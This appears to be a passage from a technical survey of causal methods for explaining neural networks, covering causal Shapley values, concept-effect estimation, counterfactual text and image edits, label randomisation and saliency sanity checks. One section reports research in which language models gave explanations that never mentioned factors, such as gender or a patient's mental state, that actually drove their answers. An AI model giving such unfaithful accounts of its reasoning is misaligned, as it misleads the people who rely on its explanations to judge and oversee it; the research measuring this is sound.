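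Causal Shapley values use v(T) = E[f(X) | do(X_T = x_T)], where do now acts on the real features instead of the numbers fed to the model. The features outside T respond to the intervention according to the causal graph. For example, setting the season changes the expected temperature, but setting the temperature does not change the season.

Suppose the average temperature is 5 °C in winter and 15 °C in autumn. If we set the season to winter first, the expected prediction falls by 600, and setting the temperature to 13 °C then raises it by 800. If we set the temperature first, the prediction rises by 200, and setting the season then changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives −300 for the season and +500 for the temperature. The same calculation for autumn gives the second row:

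| Day at 13 °C | Season (marginal) | Temperature (marginal) | Season (causal) | Temperature (causal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0 | +200 | −300 | +500 |
| Autumn | 0 | +200 | +200 | 0 |

The method also separates direct from indirect effects. The direct effect of a feature is the change in the output when the network receives the feature's new value but the distribution of the dropped features stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response to the new value. Here the season has only an indirect effect, through the temperature. Marginal values include only direct effects, so they give no credit to a root cause that affects the output only through other features.

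In this example, the conditional values would be the same as the causal ones, but only because the season affects the temperature. If a common cause linked two features, observing one would change the expected value of the other, but setting it would not. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with obesity and sleep apnoea, which might share a genetic cause or might worsen each other. The conditional values are the same in both cases, but the causal values differ.

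A variant of the method considers only orders in which causes come before their effects. On the winter day, it assigns −600 to the season and +800 to the temperature. The variant puts more weight on root causes, but its results can change when the analyst adds an arrow that has no effect. For example, suppose a network outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent coin flips is heads. When the output is 1, each flip has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first flip to the second, the variant changes these values to 0 and 1/2.

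Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, criticise both versions. They object that averaging over all orders includes cases where the analyst sets an effect without the cause that helped to produce it, such as a winter temperature without the winter. They also object that requiring causes to come first gives a cause no credit for how it works together with its effects. Their alternative, DAG-SHAP, sets single arrows of the graph, so the season's arrow to the temperature can carry the actual season while its arrow to the network carries a typical one. They show that only DAG-SHAP has four properties they consider essential, which will persuade mainly readers who agree that those properties are essential.

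### Observing a feature while setting its context

Causal knowledge can also help when the aim is to learn about the true outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The measured glucose level is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes, the average breakfast contains 60 g of carbohydrate, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10.

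Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but they become related once the glucose level is known. With a reading of 130, the chance of diabetes is about 99% for a patient who ate 20 g of carbohydrate, 21% for one who ate 60 g, and less than 0.1% for one who ate 100 g. A large breakfast explains the high reading without diabetes, so observational Shapley values count it as evidence against the disease. A careless reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

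This is an example of collider bias. Glucose is a collider, meaning that two arrows on a path point into it, so conditioning on it opens the path between breakfast and diabetes. The "cc" in cc-Shapley stands for causal context. The method observes the feature under study but sets the other features, which form its context. The contribution of feature X_j in the context of a set S is

E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

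Setting the glucose level cuts the arrows into it from breakfast and diabetes. Breakfast then gives no information about diabetes, so breakfast's value is zero, while glucose keeps its value. Nothing in the model affects what a patient eats, so setting breakfast gives the same result as observing it. Knowing what the patient ate still makes a glucose reading more informative, but the method credits this benefit to glucose.

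This example requires observing the feature itself. Do-Shapley, a related method, sets both the feature and its context. Since changing someone's glucose level in this model does not give them diabetes, do-Shapley gives every feature a value of zero. These values are correct about causes, but they do not help a doctor who wants to know which measurements indicate the disease.

Martin and Haufe also simulated a case in which body mass index raises both the risk of diabetes and the glucose level. Observational Shapley values made a high index look like evidence against diabetes, while cc-Shapley values showed it as evidence for the disease. They knew the causal graph in both examples, but analysts of real data often do not. cc-Shapley also assumes there are no unmeasured common causes, and it needs two fitted models for every feature and context. It does not suit images, because what a pixel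 in a given position represents changes from one image to the next.

A network can use a feature whose cc-Shapley value is zero. For example, a network that predicts diabetes well from glucose and breakfast has to use breakfast, and overwriting the breakfast field with a larger number would lower its output. Marginal Shapley values would correctly reflect this effect. The cc-Shapley value of zero means only that, in patients, breakfast alone gives no information about diabetes.

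### The average causal effect of an input neuron

Shapley values change features in many combinations. A simpler approach is to set one feature at a time and average over the rest. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat the network itself as a structural causal model, with an equation for each neuron. They define the average causal effect of setting input neuron x_i to a value α as

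E[y | do(x_i = α)] − baseline.

The baseline is the average of E[y | do(x_i = α)] over all values of α in the input's range, which are treated as equally likely unless the analyst has better information. The resulting curve for each input shows which values raise the output and which lower it. For a network that classifies irises, for example, the curves showed that small petals favoured one species, medium petals a second and large petals a third.

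The method assumes that inputs do not cause one another, though they may share a common cause. Neighbouring pixels fit this assumption because painting over one does not change the others. Under this assumption, setting one input does not change the distribution of the others, so the expectation is the same as in the marginal filling. The assumption fails for a network that uses its own outputs as later inputs, as some sequence networks do. For such a network, the method sets the input and runs the network forward so that the later inputs can change in response.

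Averaging over a whole dataset for every value of α would be slow. The authors instead approximate the network by a quadratic function around the average input μ, which gives

E[y | do(x_i = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(H × Cov).

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the network at μ, and Cov is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The analyst first replaces the i-th entry of μ with α and sets the covariances of x_i to zero, because a fixed input does not vary. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, a further shortcut for large inputs reduced the time per calculation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04. But μ, the average of many digit images, is a blur that doesn't look like any digit, so the approximation starts from an unrealistic input.

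One test suggests that the method can reveal which inputs a network uses. The authors generated sequences in which only the first three entries determined the class, and trained a small recurrent network that classified 98.94% of them correctly. The method gave the third entry an average causal effect of zero, which looked like an error. The authors then replaced each entry with random noise in a million test sequences. Noise in the first entry changed 1,956 predictions, noise in the second changed 9, and noise in the third changed none. The network had not learned to use the third entry, as the method had indicated.

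The method can miss features that matter only in combination. In the coin-flip network, setting either flip to heads gives the same average output, 1/2, as setting it to tails. Both average causal effects are therefore zero, although the two flips completely determine the output. Shapley values detect such interactions because they also set features together. The average causal effects also need not add up to the prediction, so an analyst cannot read them as shares of it.

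### Removing pixels and retraining

Researchers usually remove a feature from an image by painting over its pixels with black, grey, a blur or noise. They do this both to produce explanations and to check them. In a deletion test, they remove pixels from most to least important, as ranked by the explanation, and record how fast the network's score falls. In an insertion test, they start from a blurred or blank image and restore the pixels in the same order. If the explanation is right, the score should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second.

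A photograph with black patches is unlike anything in most training sets. If the score for "bicycle" falls after someone blacks out a wheel, the cause may be the loss of the wheel or the patch itself. Filling the gap with pixels from other images can also produce unrealistic inputs. Frye and colleagues filled in handwritten digits this way and got speckled patterns that no one would write. The change in score also depends on the fill. Black pixels remove little from a night scene, and a blur may leave a bicycle recognisable.

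ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", addresses the unfamiliar patches. Sara Hooker and colleagues developed it to compare explanation methods. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels in each image.
2. Remove a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, such as the top 10%.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
4. Compare its accuracy on test images with that of a network trained after the removal of the same share of pixels at random.

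If the explanation method has found the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than it does with random removal. Because the new network has trained on images with patches, the unfamiliarity of the patches no longer explains a fall in accuracy. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests, though researchers have applied it only on a small scale because testing each share of removed pixels requires training another network.

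However, retraining produces a different network from the one being explained. Suppose a network recognises bicycles only by their front wheels, and an explanation method correctly highlights them. A new network trained on images without the front wheels can learn to use the rear wheels and be just as accurate. ROAR would then count the correct explanation as a failure. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou show how this works in a linear model. After refitting without feature j, each remaining coefficient equals its old value plus a share of feature j's coefficient, and the share depends on how well the remaining features predict feature j.

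The shape of the removed area can also reveal the correct label. If an explanation method highlights the outline of a bicycle, removing those pixels leaves a bicycle-shaped hole. A new network can learn to recognise the hole, so its accuracy may stay high even though the bicycle is gone.

Retraining therefore brings the test closer to the observational question of how well the remaining pixels predict the label. Frye and colleagues demonstrated the connection on survey data about drug use. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features to predict whether someone had taken LSD, and calculated Shapley values from the models' accuracy. These values agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single model trained on all ten features, but differed from its marginal Shapley values.

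## Adding or removing a concept in an image or a text

A concept such as "car" is spread across many pixels, so an analyst has to compare the same images with and without a car to test whether a network responds to cars. Similarly, a restaurant review can convey bad service in many ways, so replacing one word does not remove the concept.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect (CaCE) of a concept C on a network f as

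CaCE(C, f) = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)],

where C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. In the street photographs, the CaCE of "car" on the bicycle score is zero. Dropping the two do-operators gives the observational version, which was 0.72.

The definition assumes a structural causal model in which noise produces the concepts, and a generating process g turns the concepts and further noise into an image. The effect depends on g, which could be the process that produces real street scenes or one that pastes the same cut-out of a car onto existing photographs. If a network recognised cars by their shadows, "car" would have an effect under the first process and perhaps none under the second. A CaCE value therefore means little unless the analyst also describes g.

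The model also assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same. Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail when concepts exclude each other. For example, a scene cannot become night-time and remain daytime. The assumption is also hard to apply when one concept affects another. Nightfall makes drivers switch on their headlights, so an analyst who sets "night" must decide whether the headlights come on. Leaving them off gives the direct effect of night on the score, and switching them on gives the total effect.

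### Three ways to carry out the intervention

The most reliable way to add or remove a concept is to control the process that generates the images. A program that draws images can draw each one twice, with and without the concept, and keep everything else the same. The average difference in the network's output is then the exact CaCE for that process. This works for synthetic images but not for real photographs, because nobody can rerun the events that produced them.

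Another way is to train a generative model to imitate the process. Goyal and colleagues use a conditional variational autoencoder, which has two parts. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder turns a code, together with a concept label and a class label, back into an image. They estimate the CaCE in two ways:

- With the decoder only, they draw a random code and generate two images from it that differ only in the concept label. They then average the difference in the network's output over many codes.
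- With the encoder and decoder, they encode a real image, flip its concept label and decode the result. They then compare the network's output for the real image with its output for the generated one.

The second estimator can measure the effect for particular images, such as those the network misclassified. In both estimators, the generator learns from the same confounded data as the network, so if nearly every bicycle in the data comes with a car, the generator may also produce a car when it generates a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues propose two diagnostic tests for this problem, but they expect the method to reduce confounding rather than remove it.

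The third way is to edit existing examples. People can do this by hand, and language models and image generators can now do it on request. Editing requires no model of how the data arose, but the analyst has to trust the editor to change the concept and nothing else.

### Coloured bars and pasted objects

Goyal and colleagues tested their estimators on images for which they could compute the true effect. Each image in the simplest dataset contains one bar, and a small network classifies the bar as horizontal or vertical. The bar is red or green, and colour is the concept whose effect they estimated. They could make colour a better or worse clue to the class by changing how often each colour appeared in each class.

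They compared the estimates with the plain conditional difference and with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). TCAV finds a direction in the network's activations that separates examples with a concept from examples without it. It then calculates the share of a class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly in that direction.

A second dataset, COCO-Miniplaces, consists of photographs of bathrooms and showers, some of which have the same object pasted in at the same size and in the same place. These two classes were chosen because networks confuse them. When the classes were easy to tell apart, the network ignored the object and the true effect was zero.

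In the table, "99/1" means that 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical bars are red, or that 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers contain the object.

| Dataset and split | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | Conditional difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60/40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 98/2 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
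| Bars, 99/1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99/50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Rooms, 60/40 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, 95/5 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Rooms, 99/1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, 99/50 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The first row repeats the car and bicycle example with a trained network. If the classes are equally large, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal. A perfect classifier that ignored colour would therefore have a conditional difference of 0.2, close to the observed 0.21. The network in the third row does use colour. Recolouring a bar changes the score by 0.58 on average, while the conditional difference is 1.00.

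TCAV's errors come from how it finds a concept's direction. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a network that responds only to an animal's colour. If 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black, the direction that separates cats from dogs may be close to the one that separates white from black. Moving along the "cat" direction then changes the output, even though the network does not use the concept "cat".

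The scores in the last column are also not effect sizes, because TCAV counts the images whose score would rise, however small the rise. A TCAV score of 1.00 is therefore compatible with a small effect. The method's developers compare each score with the scores of random concepts and count a concept as relevant only if the difference is significant. Some errors are not explained by a difference in scale. In another version of the bars, with a 90/10 split and enough training data, the network gave the same prediction whatever the colour, so the true effect was zero, but TCAV still gave 1.0.

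TCAV did better when the concept was not confounded, correctly giving colour a score of zero when both colours were equally common in each class. Yeh and colleagues also describe a study in which 50 people had to work out whether a network classified pictures by the object or by a printed caption. When shown maps of the important pixels, 52% got it right, about the rate expected from guessing, but they were almost always right when shown TCAV scores.

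The decoder-only estimates are within 0.06 of the true effect in every row. The estimator with the encoder is far off in several rows. It finds only about half of the effect at 99/1 in both datasets, and at 99/50 it gives 0.04 for the bars when the true effect is 0.39, which would lead an analyst to conclude that the network nearly ignores colour.

Goyal and colleagues do not explain the shortfall. The code for a real image may still contain the bar's colour, so flipping the label changes the colour only partly. The shortfall may also arise because the estimator compares a real image with a generated one, so any flaw in the generated image affects the result. The decoder-only method compares two generated images, so flaws they share tend to cancel out.

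The encoder did not make the estimate worse on coloured handwritten digits, where both estimates were within about 0.005 of the true effect. It also seemed accurate on photographs of celebrities, where the network classified faces as male or female and the concept was blonde hair. With 99% of the women and 1% of the men blonde, the estimate was 0.513, against 0.523 from StarGAN, a separate image generator that produces realistic changes of hair colour. The conditional difference was 0.752. However, the true effect for these photographs is unknown. If both generators changed the make-up along with the hair, their estimates would agree but both be wrong.

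### Restaurant reviews rewritten by hand

Researchers testing explanations of text classifiers had no program that could regenerate a review with one aspect changed. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to edit reviews by hand. Starting from 2,299 reviews on the booking site OpenTable, they asked the workers to change one aspect of the visit: the food, service, ambiance or noise. The workers were to make that aspect positive, negative or impossible to tell, and leave the rest of the experience alone. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter".

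This produced 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each aspect of each text, and five people gave each text an overall rating from one to five stars. The majority label matched the intended one in 99% of the edits. Two texts form a counterfactual pair if they come from the same original and differ in the label of only one aspect.

The pairs can measure an effect on human ratings as well as on a network's output. Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to predict the stars and compared the two. These are the average effects of changing an aspect from negative to positive:

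| Aspect | Change in human rating (stars) | Change in BERT's rating (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The paper describes the columns as well aligned, and the order of the aspects is the same in both. But service and ambiance affect BERT's predictions considerably more than they affect the human ratings. An explanation of BERT should therefore reproduce the effects in the right-hand column, even where they differ from the effects on human ratings.

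The dataset was built mainly to rank explanation methods. The ranking uses the individual causal concept effect, which is the change in the network's output for one review when one aspect changes. A method's error is the distance between the actual change and the change the method predicts. Of the three distance measures used, one compares the direction of the changes, one compares their size, and one compares both.

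A simple baseline did best overall. To predict how the network's output would change if the food in a review were bad, it finds a different original review with bad food and the same labels for the other aspects, then takes the difference between the network's outputs on the two reviews. Only two other methods, S-Learner and INLP, matched the best result on any of the three measures. S-Learner is a regression that predicts the network's output from the aspect labels. INLP removes a concept from the activations by repeatedly projecting out the directions that predict it. TCAV and the conditional difference did worse.

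The ranking partly reflects differences in input, because the baseline and S-Learner receive the intended change and predicted labels for every aspect, while TCAV receives neither. Even so, the top-ranked method never edits a text. It compares reviews that agree on all other aspects, which is a form of adjustment. Adjustment also gave the right answer for the street photographs without any edited images.

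### Texts from an explicit causal model

A human edit is itself only an estimate of the review that the customer would have written after a worse meal. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, therefore write down a full structural causal model and generate the texts from it. They built three datasets:

- interviews with nurses, from which a network predicts whether the nurse will experience violence at work;
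- medical forum posts, from which it predicts a disease;
- personal statements, from which it predicts the quality of a job applicant.

Each causal graph has at least eight concepts. In the nurse dataset, for instance, gender and race affect the department, and all the other concepts affect the risk of violence. The equations produce values for the concepts, and GPT-4o then writes a text from those values, a template and a persona with some personal details. GPT-4o always picks its most likely next word, so the same inputs give the same text.

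To create a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues keep the noise terms, the template and the persona, and set one concept. They then recompute everything that depends on that concept and have GPT-4o write the text again. In one example, they change a nurse from male to female. Because gender affects the department in this model, the nurse also moves from psychiatry to intensive care.

Comparing the original text with the new one measures the total effect of gender, including its effect through the department. Goyal and colleagues estimate a different quantity, because they change one concept and hold the others fixed. An auditor who wants to know whether the network treats men and women in the same job differently needs the direct effect, which this pair of texts does not isolate.

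Toker and colleagues scored eight explanation methods on five networks, with seven of the methods scored on individual texts. "Error" is the average distance from the true effect, so lower is better. "Order" is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly predicts which of two changes raises a class's score more. Guessing would give about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a model fine-tuned on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
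| Matching by predicted probabilities of the concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by exact predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by a general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by a pre-trained model without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits by a language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The matching methods search a collection of 500 texts for those that are most similar to the original but have the new value of the concept. The best of them measures similarity with a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same label as the network under study. This gives it an advantage when that network is also a DeBERTa model. Its error is 0.16 in that case, but 0.48 for GPT-4o, which is slightly below the 0.53 for matching by exact predicted concepts.

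The poor result for edits by a language model was unexpected because, as Toker and colleagues report, Gat and colleagues had found in 2023 that such edits beat matching on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each benchmark defines the correct answer. For the restaurant reviews, it comes from edits by crowdworkers, who make small changes to an existing text as language models do, so the two tend to agree. In the new datasets, the correct answer comes from the equations, which the editing model has never seen.

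Their own results suggest that the editor's failure to change the department along with the gender is only part of the explanation. Matching by exact concepts also holds the other concepts fixed, yet it has a lower error. The authors also tried four prompts on the job applications. They describe as best the prompt that tells the model which concepts may change, but in their table the prompt that fixes all other concepts has a slightly lower average error (0.54 against 0.57). The edited texts may also differ from the GPT-4o texts in other ways that affect the networks, such as style.

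The design also favours matching, because only the listed concepts, the template and the persona shape a text, and the template and persona are chosen at random. Real texts have many other properties that vary with the concept under study, and matching on known concepts would not remove the influence of those properties.

Toker and colleagues also used the pairs to compare how strongly each concept affects the networks' predictions. For the nurse interviews, they added up the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities. Changing a nurse's age gave 1.05 for a fine-tuned Qwen model and 0.30 for GPT-4o, which they had not trained on these data. They attribute the weak effects of demographic concepts on such models to training that discourages bias. That is possible, but the effects may also be weak because the models were not trained on the invented interviews and so did not learn the effects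 built into them. And changing the nurse's race affected GPT-4o's predictions more than those of any of the other four networks.

### Comparing edits with a model's stated reasons

Concept edits can test a language model's explanations of its own answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. In its explanations, it cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

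To do this systematically, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and then rewrite the question with one concept replaced or removed. They collected 50 answers to each version and used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the distribution of answers changed. This divergence cannot be negative, so opposite shifts in different questions do not cancel out as they can in a CaCE. A model's faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the model's explanations mention them.

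On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, their scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The uncertainty is large (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 on the first set), so the ranking of these now outdated models is tentative. Individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it.

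Replacing a concept and removing it can reveal different things, which an analyst would hide by reporting a single effect of the concept. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asks which is incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this could not be determined. When GPT-4o removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help with the measurements. When it swapped their wealth instead, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help, who was now the rich one. The removal suggests that mentioning wealth makes the GPT models more cautious, while the swap shows a bias in GPT-3.5 against the rich man.

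Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes makes mistakes in its edits and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. For example, if a question gives both a person's job and salary, removing the salary may change little because a model can guess it from the job. They suggest changing several concepts together in such cases.

### Edits with modern image generators

Image generators have improved greatly since the autoencoders of 2019, and researchers can now use written instructions to make a particular change to an image. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) use such edits to test models that answer questions about images. They ask a model to explain its answer, pick out the visual concepts that the explanation cites, and use the generators FLUX.2 or Gemini Image to change them one at a time. In one example, a model identifies a racket and cites its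 strings as the reason. After the generator replaces the strings with a solid surface, the model gives the same answer and still refers to the strings.

An automatic check accepts an edit only if more than 10% of the pixels in the target area change and fewer than 30% of those outside it do. A language model then judges whether the new answer and the new explanation both fit the edited image. Across 300 image and question pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of six models, passing 60% of the time, and the others passed between 44% and 57%. The automatic verdict matched the human one in 83 of the 88 cases where two human judges agreed.

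These scores do not estimate CaCE, because a model can pass even when removing a concept has no effect on its answer. For example, a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still answer "car" after the headlights are removed, and it passes as long as it stops citing them. Ding and colleagues also warn that passing does not prove that an explanation reflects the model's internal process.

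*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. The model has an internal layer of named concepts that a user can switch on and off. The aim is to find a small change that flips a classifier's decision while preserving correlations between features. Preserving these correlations should make the images more realistic, but if switching on one concept also switches on others, the change in the classifier's score no longer isolates the effect of that concept.

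A generator can also produce features instead of images. Detectors of crimes and accidents in surveillance video usually work on features that another network has extracted from the frames. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, edit those features directly. They represent each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes. A diffusion model regenerates the features twice, from the full graph and from a graph with some parts removed, and the detector scores both versions. Like the decoder-only method of Goyal and colleagues, this compares two generated inputs, so the measured effect excludes score changes caused by regeneration itself.

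Removing the chains of events that lead to an outcome changed the scores of all six detectors far more than removing the same number of random parts, even though both removals changed the features by about the same amount. This difference arose because training rewarded the model that encodes the graph for giving a graph without those chains a very different code. Without this reward, the two kinds of removal had indistinguishable effects.

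D'Amicantonio and Bondarev say they estimate CaCE, but they advise against reading the change in score as the effect of removing a concept. They interpret the change more narrowly, as the detector's dependence on the content that the graph controls. The diffusion model starts from a noisy copy of the real features, so traces of an event may remain after its entry is removed from the graph.

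## Changing labels in the data

Editing an image or a text changes the input to a trained network. An analyst can also intervene earlier, on the labels from which a network learns. The meaning of do(label = 7) for a handwritten digit is less obvious than that of do(car = present), because setting the label changes the image only if the label produced the image, rather than the reverse.

### Three ways a label and an image can be related

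Let X be the image and Y the label. Suppose first that the label produces the image, because someone decides to write a 7 and then draws it. The image is X = g(Y, N), where the noise N covers the hand, the pen and the paper and is independent of Y. Under do(Y = 7), the images are g(7, N). The recorded images with the label 7 are also g(7, N), and N has the same distribution among them because it is independent of Y. Therefore

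P(X | do(Y = 7)) = P(X | Y = 7).

Now suppose that the image produces the label, because an annotator looks at a finished drawing and decides what it is. The label is Y = h(X, N), and do(Y = 7) deletes this equation. The equation for the image does not contain Y, so the images stay as they were:

P(X | do(Y = 7)) = P(X).

The result is a collection of all ten digits, each with the label 7.

Neither equation need hold if the label produces the image and a confounder U affects both. The adjustment formula then gives

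P(X | do(Y = 7)) = Σ_u P(X | Y = 7, U = u) P(U = u),

which can differ from P(X | Y = 7). For example, suppose that half of the digits in a collection come from French forms, where everyone crosses their sevens, and half from American forms, where nobody does. Sevens make up 30% of the French digits and 10% of the American ones. Of the recorded sevens, 75% are crossed. If everyone had to write a 7, 50% of the images would be crossed sevens. In the collection as a whole, the figure is 15%.

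If the image produces the label, a confounder does not change the result of do(Y = 7), because Y is still absent from the equation for the image. The confounder matters when someone sets the image. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) gives an example in which a hidden variable both adds a vertical bar to an image and makes a response to the image more likely. A horizontal bar in the image also makes the response more likely. The two bars predict the response equally well, but only the horizontal bar affects the response when someone draws it into an image.

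### Two readings of handwritten digits

Researchers disagree about whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, say that the label causes the image, since the intention to write a 7 sets off the movements that produce it. On this view, a network that recognises digits predicts a cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction. Chalupka and colleagues, whose coarsening theorem connects observed classes of images to causal ones, instead treat the label as a person's answer to whether an image contains a 7, so the image causes the label.

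The two groups use "label" for different variables, the writer's intention and the reader's judgement. These differ when a hurried 7 looks like a 1. They can also be causally linked, with the intention producing the image and the image producing the judgement. In that case, setting the intention changes the image, while setting the judgement changes only the recorded label. To know what do(label) means for a dataset, an analyst needs to find out how its labels were recorded.

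Some indirect evidence supports the first reading. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that if images caused labels, the distribution of images would contain no information about how to label them, so extra unlabelled images would not help a classifier. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that such images usually do help, and describes the anticausal reading of digits as a dominant viewpoint. But unlabelled images would also help if intentions caused images and images caused judgements, so the evidence does not show that the recorded labels are intentions.

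### Faces with moustaches

Photographs usually have several labels, and these can affect one another. *CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) describes an image generator that models these effects. It is a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator first produces a set of labels for a face, such as "male", "smiling" and "mustache", following a causal graph that the researchers supply. It then turns the labels and some noise into an image.

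The graph has an arrow from "male" to "mustache". To condition on Mustache = 1, the researchers ran the first stage many times and kept only the sets of labels that included a moustache. Almost all the resulting faces were male, as in the training photographs. To sample under do(Mustache = 1), they fixed that label and let the first stage produce the others as usual. This cuts the arrow, so the share of men stayed at 42%, as in the whole dataset, and the generator produced women with moustaches.

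The same thing happens in less extreme cases. In the causal graph, smiling causes an open mouth. In the dataset, 48% of people are smiling, compared with 76% of those whose mouths are slightly open. Under do(Mouth Slightly Open = 1), the share of people smiling stays at 48%, because opening someone's mouth does not make them smile.

Sex is a confounder because it affects both whether someone has a moustache and the rest of their face. Sampling under do(Mustache = 1) therefore amounts to adjusting for sex. But the dataset contains no women with moustaches, so the generator has to extrapolate, and the guarantee Kocaoglu and colleagues prove does not cover this case. They report that the extrapolation works if they do not train the generator for too long.

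The interventional images also depend on the supplied graph. When the researchers connected all the labels and then reversed every arrow, the first stage still learned to reproduce the recorded labels almost perfectly. But if "mustache" caused "male", setting the "mustache" label would make the person a man. A good fit to the data is therefore not evidence that the images show the effect of an intervention.

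### Training on random labels

In these examples, changing a label changes the image, but when an analyst edits the labels in a stored training set, the images stay the same, however they arose. The analyst then trains a new network on the edited data, which isn't done when swapping the label in the loss of a finished network. The edit can change the whole network, which is a function of the images, the labels and the random choices made in training.

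The best-known experiment of this kind replaced every label. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then trained them again after giving each photograph a random class. They kept the design of each network and the training settings the same. These are the accuracies without data augmentation or weight decay, two common ways to limit overfitting:

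| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

With random labels, the networks could learn nothing that applied to new photographs, so test accuracy fell to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing. But they still memorised the training set, and training took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, with a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

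In other runs, Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted all of them, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Since only the labels differed between runs, the link between labels and images must account for the rise in test error. A network's size or design alone therefore cannot explain why it generalises. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the result as a puzzle for classical learning theory. The result also means that perfect training accuracy does not show that a network has learned anything general about the classes.

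### The data randomisation test

Random labels can also be used to test explanation methods. A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most to a network's output, in the simplest version by the size of the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. Until 2018, researchers mostly judged such maps by eye. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed checking whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. Their data randomisation test has three steps:

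1. Train one network on the true labels and another of the same design on shuffled labels.
2. Use the same method to make a saliency map of the same image for each network.
3. Compare the maps. If they are alike, the method is not sensitive to the relationship between images and labels that the first network learned.

A companion to the random-label test replaces a trained network's weights with random values. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed both tests. For an MNIST image of a zero, most methods produced similar maps for a network trained on the true labels and one trained on random labels, although the second network could only guess the digit. Numerical comparisons sometimes showed differences between maps that looked alike.

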